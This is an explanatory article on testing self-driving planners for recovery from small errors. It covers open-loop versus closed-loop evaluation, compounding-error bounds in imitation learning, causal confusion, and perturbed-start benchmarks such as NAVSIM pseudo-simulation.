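# Testing whether driving planners recover from small errors: compounding error, perturbed starts and the Navhard benchmark

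## What is a driving planner, and how is it tested?

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers train many of today's planners on recordings of human driving, from which the planner learns to produce the path the driver took given what the driver could see. Such a planner can closely match human drivers on recorded scenes and still leave the road when it drives by itself, because its small errors carry the car to places where no recorded driver went. Tests that use only the recorded path miss this failure, so researchers have built others that start the car slightly off that path and check whether the planner steers it back.

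### From camera images to steering

Researchers call the car that the planner under test is driving the ego vehicle. Planners differ in what information they have about the road. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how camera-based planners handle turns, describes NAVSIM as the main benchmark on which research groups now compare such planners. A NAVSIM planner can use images from eight cameras around the car, the car's speed and acceleration, and a driving command. It gets all of this for the present moment and for three earlier moments half a second apart, so it has a short history of the car's motion. Laser-scanner data are also available.

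The command is "left", "straight" or "right". The planner needs it because the same picture of a junction fits a driver who is about to turn and one who is about to cross. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, derive the command from the route. Their code finds the point 20 metres ahead of the car along the centre of the route's lane. If that point is more than two metres to the left of the car, the command is "left". If it is more than two metres to the right, the command is "right", and otherwise it is "straight". The command gives only a rough direction, so the planner has to find the lane, the kerb and the other cars in the images.

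The planner outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds as a list of poses. Each pose gives the car's intended position and heading (the direction it should point). With one pose every half second, the list has eight entries. If the car goes straight ahead at 10 metres per second, the poses lie 5, 10, 15 metres ahead, and so on up to 40.

A second program, the controller, compares the planned poses with the car's current motion and works out the steering and the acceleration or braking needed to follow them. In NAVSIM the controller is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances following the plan closely against avoiding harsh commands. A simplified model of the vehicle then computes where those commands take it, ten times per simulated second. When a planner drives a real car or one in a simulator, it replans often. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained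 Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the controller applies the first command, the car moves, and the planner receives new images and makes a new plan. In the two simulators used in the paper, HUGSIM and AlpaSim, the cycle takes 250 and 100 milliseconds respectively, so most of each four-second plan is never driven.

### Copying drivers and following rules

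Imitation learning means training a planner to reproduce what recorded human or expert drivers did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training goal as

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the car's sensors recorded at moment $i$, $y_i$ is what the expert did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the planner with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $L$ measures the gap between the planner's output and the expert's action. Training changes $\theta$ until the average gap is small. The sum covers only situations in the recorded drives, so if the car never drifts out of its lane in those recordings, training does not determine what the planner will do when it drifts.

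*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1980s network that turned road images into steering commands, and to PilotNet, which did the same on real roads in 2016 with a modern network. Later planners mostly output trajectories instead of steering angles, partly because engineers can check a trajectory against the road and the traffic before the car follows it.

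A rule-based planner contains explicit instructions in place of learned behaviour. The classic one is the Intelligent Driver Model, IDM for short, which keeps to the centre of a lane and sets the acceleration by a formula:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car accelerates until its speed $v$ reaches the target $v_0$. As the gap $s$ to the car in front shrinks towards the safety margin $s^*$, the last term grows to $a$ and cancels the first, so the car stops accelerating or slows down. The engineer picks the limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$ by hand.

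*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) extended IDM into PDM-Closed, which researchers still use as a strong comparison. The planner generates 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions (the lane centre and one metre to either side). It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction, then scores the results for safety, progress and comfort and picks the best. If that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard. PDM-Closed has no training data, so drifting cannot take the car into situations unlike those it was trained on. It recomputes its candidates from the lane centre wherever the car is, so a car that has drifted gets a plan that leads back.

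A privileged planner gets the true map and the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it never misjudges where the lane is or overlooks a cyclist. A camera-based planner must work out from its images that it is off the lane centre before it can steer back. When a privileged planner outscores a camera-based one, some of the difference may come from perception rather than planning.

### Open loop and closed loop

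The two basic ways to test a planner are open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. In open-loop evaluation, the planner produces a plan for each recorded situation, and each plan is scored but does not affect what the planner receives next. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Ordinary driving is closed-loop because a driver's mistakes affect what happens next, but most closed-loop testing is done in simulation for safety reasons, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out.

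The simulator nuPlan supports both. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024) built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A typical test scene lasts 15 seconds. In closed loop, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the ego vehicle by following IDM. Planners in the simulation receive the map and the positions of objects instead of camera images, so all of them are privileged.

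In one nuPlan scene from Dauner and colleagues, IDM picks a different lane from the human driver. Its plan lies far from the human path, so it gets a low open-loop score, yet in closed loop the car stays on the road to the end. PDM-Open, a small learned planner, predicts a path along the human driver's lane and scores well in open loop. But half a second into the closed-loop simulation, it is already extrapolating its own errors, and the car eventually veers off the road.

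The same reversal appeared across their whole test set of 1,118 scenes, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Kind | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 77 |

Rule-based planners no longer have the lead they hold in that table. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compiles nuPlan results in which PDM-Closed still scores 92.1 with reactive traffic, but the learned planner GIGAFLOW scores 93.8. The paper's own planner, also called Mosaic, chooses at each step between a rule-based plan and a learned one, and scores 94.2. However, GIGAFLOW learned by trial and error in simulation, not by copying drivers. FlowDrive, which learned from recorded driving, scores 85.4 without rule-based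 help. The simulated traffic may also inflate the rule-based planners' scores, since it follows IDM too. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced it with learned traffic that behaves more realistically, the learned planners improved and the rule-based ones lost their advantage.

### Distance from the human path

The open-loop scores above rest mainly on displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and the positions the human driver reached. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of that distance over all points of the plan, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point. Both take little computation, but they can be misleading. Suppose one plan runs parallel to the human path, one metre to the side, in a wide and empty lane, so its ADE is one metre. A second plan matches the human path at seven of eight points but puts the eighth four metres to the left,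 in front of an oncoming lorry. ADE ranks the second plan higher because its average error is only half a metre.

Real planners show the effect. In closed-loop drives with the planner VaVAM, Zhang and colleagues found that plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in drives that reached the end (2.0 metres). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared displacement error with closed-loop scores for seven planners and found no significant correlation, though seven is a small sample. *ContinualDrive* (2026) reports that, for successive updates of a single planner, PlanTF, changes in displacement error ranked the updates much as closed-loop driving did. But a release check based on average displacement error would have approved 6 of 12 updates, and all six had lower closed-loop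 scores than the version they were meant to replace.

A better measure would fix only part of the problem, because an open-loop test also starts every plan from the human driver's position. Suppose a planner steers slightly too far left, shifting the car by 10 centimetres each second. In an open-loop test, its plan from a recorded frame is 40 centimetres off after four seconds. The next frame puts the car back where the human driver had it, so the planner never has to plan from 40 centimetres off the line, let alone from a metre. In a closed-loop test the shift stays, and after ten seconds the car is a metre to the left unless the planner has corrected it. An open-loop test can't show whether the planner would do so. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) gives this limitation as a reason for building the second version of NAVSIM.

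*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the benchmark, scores a plan by what happens to the car, not by its distance from the human path. It shows the planner one recorded view, takes its four-second plan and keeps that plan fixed while a simple overhead simulation moves the car along it. The other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the car leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user, the scene scores zero. Otherwise the score reflects progress, safety margins and comfort. A safe plan in a different part of the road can therefore score as well as the human one. The benchmark also leaves out scenes that are too easy, so a car that just holds its speed and direction gets about 21 points out of 100 on the test set, against 95 for the human driver.

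Planners have since nearly matched the human score. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the best planner, DrivoR, scores 93.7 and the human scores 94.6. But each plan starts from a pose that a human driver had reached. The NAVSIM paper warns that a high score does not always imply good closed-loop driving, partly because the test leaves out compounding error, the growth of error as each mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

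### A car one metre to the left

A perturbed start creates the missing situation directly by moving the car away from the recorded drive and letting the planner begin there. For example, a car 1.9 metres wide might travel at 10 metres per second along a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, starting one metre to the left of the lane centre and pointing five degrees to the left. Its left side is then about 20 centimetres over the lane marking. If it carries on in that direction, it moves another 87 centimetres sideways every second, and after four seconds its middle is 4.5 metres from the lane centre, well into the next lane or off the road.

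Existing tests use offsets of about this size. Gao and colleagues start cars 25 metres before a junction, some of them half a metre to the side, turned by three degrees, or one metre per second too fast or too slow. Cao and colleagues place cars up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path and render the camera views from those positions in advance, a method they call pseudo-simulation. Human drivers correct such errors routinely, but a planner trained only on well-centred cars receives images from an angle that may not have appeared in its training data. The tests check whether its next plan brings the car back into the lane without hitting anything. It is a further question whether a planner that does this in a test will also recover from its own errors when it has to keep driving.

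## Why can a small error grow into a failure?

A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in four seconds. If it points one degree left of the lane's direction the whole time, it drifts 60 × sin 1° ≈ 1.05 metres left. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so its left wheels cross the marking after about three seconds.

The same one-degree error does no harm if the planner steers back within a second, because by then the car has drifted only 26 centimetres off its line. Whether small errors stay small depends mostly on how the planner reacts when the car is slightly off course.

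### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

A one-line model captures the difference:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + c$$

Here $e_t$ is the car's distance from the lane centre at step $t$, $c$ is the new error the planner adds at each step, and $a$ is the share of the old error that remains after the planner reacts to it. Suppose the car starts at the lane centre and the planner acts ten times a second, adding 2 centimetres of error each time.

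| Value of $a$ | Error after 4 seconds | Error after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.35 m | 0.40 m |
| 1 | 0.80 m | 2.0 m |
| 1.05 | 2.4 m | 52 m |

With $a = 0.95$, the planner removes 5% of the error at each step. The error levels off at 40 centimetres, where the 5% that the planner removes equals the 2 centimetres that it adds. With $a = 1$, the planner ignores the offset and every error stays. With $a = 1.05$, its reaction makes the offset worse, perhaps because it misjudges where the lane is when the camera sees the markings from an unusual angle. (The 52 metres only mean that the car left the road long before.)

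Corrective behaviour keeps $a$ below 1. An open-loop test gives little information about $a$, because every plan starts with $e_0 = 0$. All three planners in the table are off by the same 2 centimetres in their first step.

This growth is called compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes it as a gap between on-expert error and trajectory error. Training reduces on-expert error, which is the planner's error in situations from the expert's own drives. Passengers, however, experience trajectory error, which is how far the planner's drive departs from the expert's.

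The two can differ widely because the recordings contain few examples with $e$ near a metre. Covariate shift is the term for this difference between the states in the training data and the states the planner reaches when it drives. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues credit Pomerleau, who built the ALVINN network, with first observing it in 1989.

### The quadratic bound

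*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses the worst-case effect of small errors in behaviour cloning, the plain form of imitation learning that only fits a planner to the expert's recorded actions. A drive has $T$ steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, which could be 1 whenever the car is out of its lane. In situations from the expert's drives, the planner's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step.

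The bound follows in four steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the planner has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is in the same states as the expert and has no extra cost.
2. The chance that the first mistake has happened by a given step is at most the sum of the chances at the separate steps, which is at most $T\varepsilon$.
3. After the first mistake, assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at any one step is then at most $T\varepsilon$.
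4. There are $T$ steps, so the extra cost of the whole drive is at most $T \times T\varepsilon$.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the planner drives and $J(\pi^*)$ the cost when the expert does. A longer drive gives the planner more chances to make a first mistake, and it also leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. That is where the square comes from.

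Take a one-minute drive with ten steps per second, so $T = 600$, and a chance of 0.001 of a mistake at each step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a formula for a planner that never gets back on track. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end. The expected number of bad steps is therefore

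$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx 149$$

About 55% of such drives contain no mistake. In the other 45%, a planner that never recovers has 330 bad steps on average, more than half of the minute. A planner that recovers within ten steps of each mistake makes about 0.6 mistakes per drive. At ten bad steps per mistake, it averages about 6 bad steps per drive. Over two minutes, the gap widens to about 502 bad steps without recovery and about 12 with it.

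The bound allows 360 bad steps for the one-minute drive, so it is loose here by a factor of more than two. However, errors can grow with the square of $T$, as the bound does. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its last output as the next input. For small $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong outputs is proportional to $T^2\varepsilon$. With the numbers above, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 126 wrong outputs in 600.

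### When a mistake can be undone

Both planners in the example make mistakes equally often, and they differ only in what happens next. Ross and colleagues express this with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs ten steps to put things right, $u$ is about 10. They proved that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

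The proof uses drives in which the planner controls the car up to some step and the expert finishes the drive. Moving the handover one step later changes the number of bad steps only if the planner and the expert disagree at that step, and then by no more than $u$. Moving it from the beginning of the drive to the end takes $T$ such moves, each adding at most $u$ times the chance of a disagreement. With $u = 10$, $T = 600$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 6 bad steps, as in the example.

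This property of a task is called recoverability, and on the road it varies from moment to moment. A car that has drifted a metre to the left on an empty street needs a few seconds to return, so $u$ is a few dozen steps. If a lorry is coming the other way, the same drift can cause a collision that affects the rest of the drive. Then $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. For this reason, *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) objects to theories that rely on recoverability. The condition holds only if any wrong action does little damage, which is often untrue when safety is at stake.

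In the quadratic bound, $\varepsilon$ is the planner's error rate in the expert's states, but in the bound with $u$ it is the error rate in the states that the planner reaches. A human driver could easily bring a car back from half a metre off the line, so $u$ is small, but that doesn't help if the planner has never had to do it and usually gets it wrong. Behaviour cloning makes the error rate small only in the expert's states. Methods such as DAgger ask the expert what to do in states that the planner has reached, with the aim of making the error rate small there.

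Spencer and colleagues link the two error rates with a third number, $C$, which is the highest ratio, over all states, between how often the planner is in a state and how often the expert is. Behaviour cloning then causes at most the smaller of $T C u\,\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ extra bad steps, with $\varepsilon$ measured in the expert's states. Suppose human drivers spend one step in 1,000 at half a metre or more from the lane centre and the planner spends one in 50. If no other ratio is higher, $C$ is 20 and the bound for the one-minute drive is 120 bad steps, compared with 360 from $T^2\varepsilon$. If the recordings contain no positions that far from the centre, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

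They call the case with a finite $C$ the "Goldilocks" regime and suspect that it is fairly common in practice. It lies between an easy regime, where the planner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and enough data drives the error to zero, and a hard one, where the planner can't do this and the expert also never visits some states. They found that the benchmarks imitation-learning researchers commonly used at the time were all in the easy regime, and that plain behaviour cloning solved them well. Success on those benchmarks was therefore weak evidence that a method could handle compounding error.

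### Can a better training method avoid the quadratic growth?

In the worst case, no method can. Rajaraman and colleagues considered tasks with a finite set $S$ of states and a planner that learns from $N$ recorded drives. For any learning method, they constructed a task in which the expected extra cost is at least proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

so a drive twice as long needs four times as many recordings for the same result. This remains true if the planner can ask the expert for advice while it drives. The difficulty lies in states that never came up during learning, where the planner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, and the constructed task makes a wrong guess costly for the rest of the drive. Plain behaviour cloning already reaches this rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. When the planner knows how actions change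 the state, a different method improves the rate by a factor of at least $\sqrt{T}$.

A more optimistic result came in 2024, when Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning can avoid any penalty for the length of the drive. As Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate it, the extra cost for an expert without randomness is at most about

$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

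where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $\Pi$ is the set of planners among which training can choose, and $R$ is the most that a whole drive can cost. The formula does not contain $T$.

This is because the result measures error over whole drives. Training uses the log loss, which is large when the planner gives a low probability to the action the expert took. The sum of the log loss over a drive is the negative log of the probability that the planner would have chosen the expert's entire sequence of actions, so training with it fits the planner to whole drives. A planner that departs from the expert in one drive out of 100 can fail in at most one drive out of 100, however long each failure lasts.

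Avoiding a penalty for longer drives requires a cost $R$ that doesn't grow with the length of the drive. That is reasonable if only crashes count, but if every second outside the lane counts, $R$ grows with $T$ and the penalty returns. The set $\Pi$ must also contain the expert. Human drivers fall outside it to some degree, because they use mirrors, sounds and knowledge of the area that a camera-based planner doesn't have. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) showed that when $\Pi$ lacks the expert, the error of standard log-loss training, measured against the best planner in the set, grows with the length of the sequence. For any training goal of this general type, the growth is at least proportional to the length.

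The last condition is that the expert makes no random slips. Sriraman and colleagues model an expert who takes a random action in a share $\eta$ of steps, and they ask how much data a planner needs to match the same expert without the slips. If the planner learns from recordings alone, that amount contains the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. With slips in 1% of steps over 600 steps, this factor multiplies the data needed by more than 400. Asking the expert about states that the planner reaches removes the exponential growth. The result matters less for a planner that only has to drive as well as the human did, slips included.

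### Steering has no exact match

All the bounds so far count mistakes, where a mistake is any action that differs from the expert's. That works for choices such as "left" or "right", but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so in practice a planner never matches the human exactly. Steering 2.31 degrees where the human steered 2.30 counts as a mistake. The planner's $\varepsilon$ is then 1, and the quadratic bound allows $T^2$ bad steps, which is uninformative because a drive of $T$ steps can contain at most $T$ bad ones.

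*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyses this case, measuring how far the planner's actions are from the expert's instead of counting mistakes. It assumes very forgiving conditions. The system is exponentially stable both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control, which means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The expert is deterministic and reacts smoothly, so similar states lead to similar actions. The planner learns only from recordings and does not know how the system responds to its actions.

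Even so, they constructed a family of tasks in which every smooth planner without memory has, on at least one task, an expected extra cost of at least

$$\text{constant} \times \min\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \text{cap}\}$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is an error that a good method can reach in the expert's states after $n$ recorded drives. The cap depends on how sharply the planner's actions may change from one state to the next. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 7 after 40 steps and about 132 after 100. The result holds however the planner is trained, and it covers planners that add random noise to their actions, as long as the noise is the same in every state.

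The construction uses two systems that look identical in every recorded drive and differ only in how they respond to an error in a direction that the recordings never contain. The planner has no information about which system it is in, so its reaction to such an error, $a$, must be the same in both. In one setting, each step multiplies the size of the error by $|1.2 + a|$ in the first system and by $|0.95 - a|$ in the second. Doing nothing ($a = 0$) lets the error grow by 20% per step in the first system. A reaction of $a = -0.3$ shrinks the error in the first system but makes it grow by 25% per step in the second. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, gives growth of 7.5% per step in both, which turns an error of 1 centimetre into 18 centimetres after 40 steps and almost 14 metres after 100.

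Errors can grow even in systems that are stable when left alone. In the first system, an error in the unrecorded direction sets off a motion in the recorded direction, which pushes the error back. The expert's actions cancel that push, but the expert makes up for it with a correction that the recordings don't show. A planner that copies only the visible actions also cancels the push, but it doesn't make the correction. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system over 32 steps and found that the planner's own runs got worse during training while its error on unseen expert data kept falling. Even random actions did better than the learned planners.

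The 2026 paper *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* similarly shows, in its first theorem, that a planner with a standard guarantee on its training error can still have an error that grows as $2^T$ when it acts.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found conditions that prevent this growth. If the planner and the system are stable together, the extra cost is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the expert's states. That multiple contains $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the factor by which disturbances shrink per step. Similarly, in the model at the start of this section, $a = 0.95$ makes the error level off at $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ times the 2 centimetres added per step. Behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth if the expert can stabilise the system and the recorded states are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Planners that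 have memory, use more complex randomness or commit to several actions at once (action chunking) can also avoid it in the particular tasks the paper constructs. But if the system is unstable without the expert, some tasks can make the error double at every step for any method that learns only from recordings.

### Which assumptions fit a car?

A car's steering and acceleration are continuous, as are the poses that a planner outputs. Results that count exact matches therefore apply only after someone rounds these values to a limited set of options, and the rounding error can itself compound.

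It is less clear whether a self-driving car has the stability that Simchowitz and colleagues assume. The controller keeps the car close to the planned path, but each new plan starts from wherever the car is. If the planner draws a path parallel to the lane and half a metre to the left, the controller follows it accurately and the car stays half a metre to the left. In the simple model, this is $a = 1$. Only the planner can bring the car back to the correct line. Without corrective planning, the car is therefore less stable than the systems in the theorem, although it doesn't swerve away by itself as an unstable system would. A competent human driver does return the car to its lane, so one condition of the positive result holds. The other condition is that the recordings are widely spread. Recordings of ordinary driving meet it for small deviations, but hardly at all for a car that is a metre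 off the line and at an angle.

The exponential result rests on two assumptions that fit cars poorly. The first is that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know well how a car responds to steering, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the system can avoid the problem by considering only planners that keep it stable. But behaviour cloning does not use this knowledge, and nobody has an equally good model of how other drivers respond. The second assumption is that the planner is a smooth function of the present moment alone, which many planners are not. A NAVSIM planner receives a short history of the car's motion, and some planners, such as DiffusionDrive, generate trajectories from random noise. The theorem's proof does not cover such planners, but their errors may still grow.

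### Copying the last action

Past motion is a useful input, but a planner may learn from it just to repeat the last action. Suppose a recorded car waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then pulls away. At ten steps per second, repeating the last action is correct for the whole wait and wrong only at the one step where the driver sets off, so the error rate is about 0.5%. A planner that has learned this rule matches the recording almost perfectly, but when it controls the car, it never leaves the light.

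*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this type of failure causal misidentification, in which the planner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. As a result, a planner can drive worse when it receives more information, especially about its own past. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common case, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several such shortcuts available to driving planners: the previous action, the ego vehicle's own speed and motion, and the target point that marks where the route leads. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to networks that mix the car's motion with the view of the scene early on, and reports that processing them separately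 reduces the planner's dependence on the motion.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. Their example is a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking nearly always goes on braking, so the planner learns to treat earlier braking as a cue to brake. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it brakes again. They regard this as covariate shift, made especially visible because the planner's actions feed directly into its later inputs. They argue that nothing is confounded in the technical sense, since all the relevant variables are in the data, and that behaviour cloning would learn the right rule from unlimited recordings covering every combination of past action and situation. They accept that the causal account is correct when the driver reacts to something the planner can't observe, and that even unlimited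 data would not help then.

The disagreement affects what an engineer should do because it is about whether more data solves the problem. More recordings of the same kind may not solve it, because waiting cars go on waiting in those too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an extreme case in robot control, where part of a network can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its own input, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. This is consistent with the argument of Spencer and colleagues, which requires data in which the copied value and the right answer differ. The 2026 paper concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either name, and that no fix for one shortcut has yet been shown to work for another.

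Starting a car in an unusual state is one way to create such data. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find out which inputs influence the expert's actions, then hide the others from the learner. They tested the method on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target. Similarly, if a car starts at an angle to its lane, repeating the last action takes it out of the lane, which distinguishes a planner that relies on this shortcut from one that responds to the road.

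### Bounds are not forecasts

None of these theorems predicts how a given planner will drive. An upper bound such as $T^2\varepsilon$ caps the number of bad steps but doesn't predict how many will occur, and it soon becomes uninformative. With a mistake rate of 0.01 instead of 0.001, it allows 3,600 bad steps in a drive of only 600 steps. The lower bounds of Rajaraman and colleagues and of Simchowitz and colleagues prove that bad tasks exist, but not that driving on an ordinary street is one of them. The base of 1.05 in the exponential result comes from the mathematical construction, not from measurements of a car.

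An average error rate also doesn't show where the mistakes happen. If one planner makes its mistakes on straight, empty roads and another makes them while turning across oncoming traffic, both can have $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the same bound of 360 bad steps, but only the second is likely to crash. To tell them apart, an engineer needs to know how serious a mistake is at each place, which states the planner drifts into and how often it makes mistakes there. Recordings of good human driving contain little information about any of these, so the engineer has to let the planner drive or place it off the human path and see what it does.

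## How can a test start a planner off the human driver's path?

To test what a planner does half a metre off the human driver's path, an engineer can place the car there before the drive begins or knock it off course during the drive. The planner can then drive for several seconds or produce just one plan. The engineer also has to choose how far to move the car and what counts as recovering.

### Three ways to move the car

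The most direct method is to start the car off the human driver's path, for example one metre to the left, and let the planner drive from there in a closed-loop simulation. Because the planner keeps replanning, the engineer can see the whole return, including any new mistakes on the way. The engineer also controls the offset exactly and can increase it until the planner fails. The drawback is the amount of computation. A planner that acts 20 times a second must be called 100 times in a five-second test, and a camera-based planner needs new images for every call.

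A test can also push the car off course during the drive. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) describes an early example, run in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers overrode the planner's steering with a 30-degree command for 300 milliseconds, then returned control. On a route with two right-angle turns, a behaviour-cloning planner hit the guardrail after the second push. A planner trained with a world model, a network that predicts how the situation changes after each action, finished the route. The researchers judged the results by eye from the driven paths and gave no recovery rate, so the test illustrates the difference between the planners more than it measures it.

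A push of this kind fixes the steering command, but the car deviates more at higher speeds, so a planner that drives slowly gets an easier test. If the 30 degrees is the front-wheel angle and the wheelbase is 2.7 metres, geometry gives a turn of about 11 degrees at 3 metres per second and 18 degrees at 5.

The third design is the pseudo-simulation of Cao and colleagues, which scores one plan from a shifted view rendered in advance. In their comparison with nuPlan, a scenario took 13 planner calls on average, against 80 for an eight-second closed-loop drive. The calls can run in parallel because none depends on another, but preparing each scene takes one to two hours of computing.

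*Comfortably Stuck* points out that this design is weak because the planner never gets to revise its plan. Suppose a planner always plans to drive straight for one second and then steer back to the lane. If the test scores a single plan, the car returns to its lane. In closed loop, where the planner makes a new plan every quarter of a second, the car drives only the straight part of each plan and never returns. The test can also err the other way, by penalizing a poor first plan that the next one would have corrected.

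| Design | Cost | Realism | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset start, then closed loop | Planner call and new images at every step | Someone has to construct the car's past | The whole return, and the largest offset the planner can handle |
| Push during the drive | The same, plus the drive up to the push | The car's past is its own, but the push is artificial | The response to a sudden error |
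| One plan from a view rendered in advance | One call per start, after hours of preparation | Images come from real streets, but the car follows one plan for four seconds | Whether the first plan leads back |

### A view from where no camera was

CARLA can draw the street equally well from any position, but its images look artificial. Real recordings show the street only from the human driver's path. Most tests based on them now use Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds the scene from the recorded images as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that can be drawn from new viewpoints. The further the viewpoint is from the recorded path, the more blur and holes appear.

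A planner that fails in such a view may have planned badly, or it may have been unable to make out the road. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, set a limit on how far to trust the images by using the planner's own object detection. For a sideways offset $\delta$, they calculate

$$\rho(\delta) = \frac{\text{detection score at offset } \delta}{\text{detection score on the recorded path}}$$

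and trust the images out to the largest offset at which $\rho$ is still at least 0.9. With a network that repairs the rendered images, this limit was 3 metres for the planner UniAD and 2 metres for the planner VAD. They also set a heading limit of 10 degrees.

The ratio leaves out any performance the planner loses because the images are rendered. On one set of 17 scenes, UniAD's detection score was 0.380 with real images, 0.265 with rendered images from the recorded path and 0.242 with rendered images from 3 metres to the side. Rendering accounted for most of this loss. In closed loop, UniAD's driving score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 as the starting offset grew from zero to 3 metres. Li and colleagues conclude that worse object detection does not explain the fall, though UniAD may have misjudged other things, such as the lane.

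Cao and colleagues separate the effect of rendering from that of the perturbed start by also rendering the views that the real camera recorded. The planner LTF, trained only on real images, scored 62.3 on the real views, 61.0 on rendered copies of them, and 44.2 on rendered views from perturbed starts. Rendering alone therefore lowered the score by about one point. The remaining drop of about 17 points cannot be attributed to the offset alone, because the perturbed starts also come four seconds later, when the traffic and the road ahead may be harder.

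### A past that fits the new position

Many planners receive a short history of the car's motion, and a sudden change of position makes that history false. If the simulator moves a car one metre to the left between two frames half a second apart, the planner's inputs imply that it is sliding sideways at 2 metres per second. The planner may fail because of this impossible motion rather than the offset.

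The simplest remedy is to fill the history with copies of the first frame. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, does this after each reset for a planner with a quarter-second history. This suits a car that starts from rest, but if the car starts out moving, the copied frames show it standing still.

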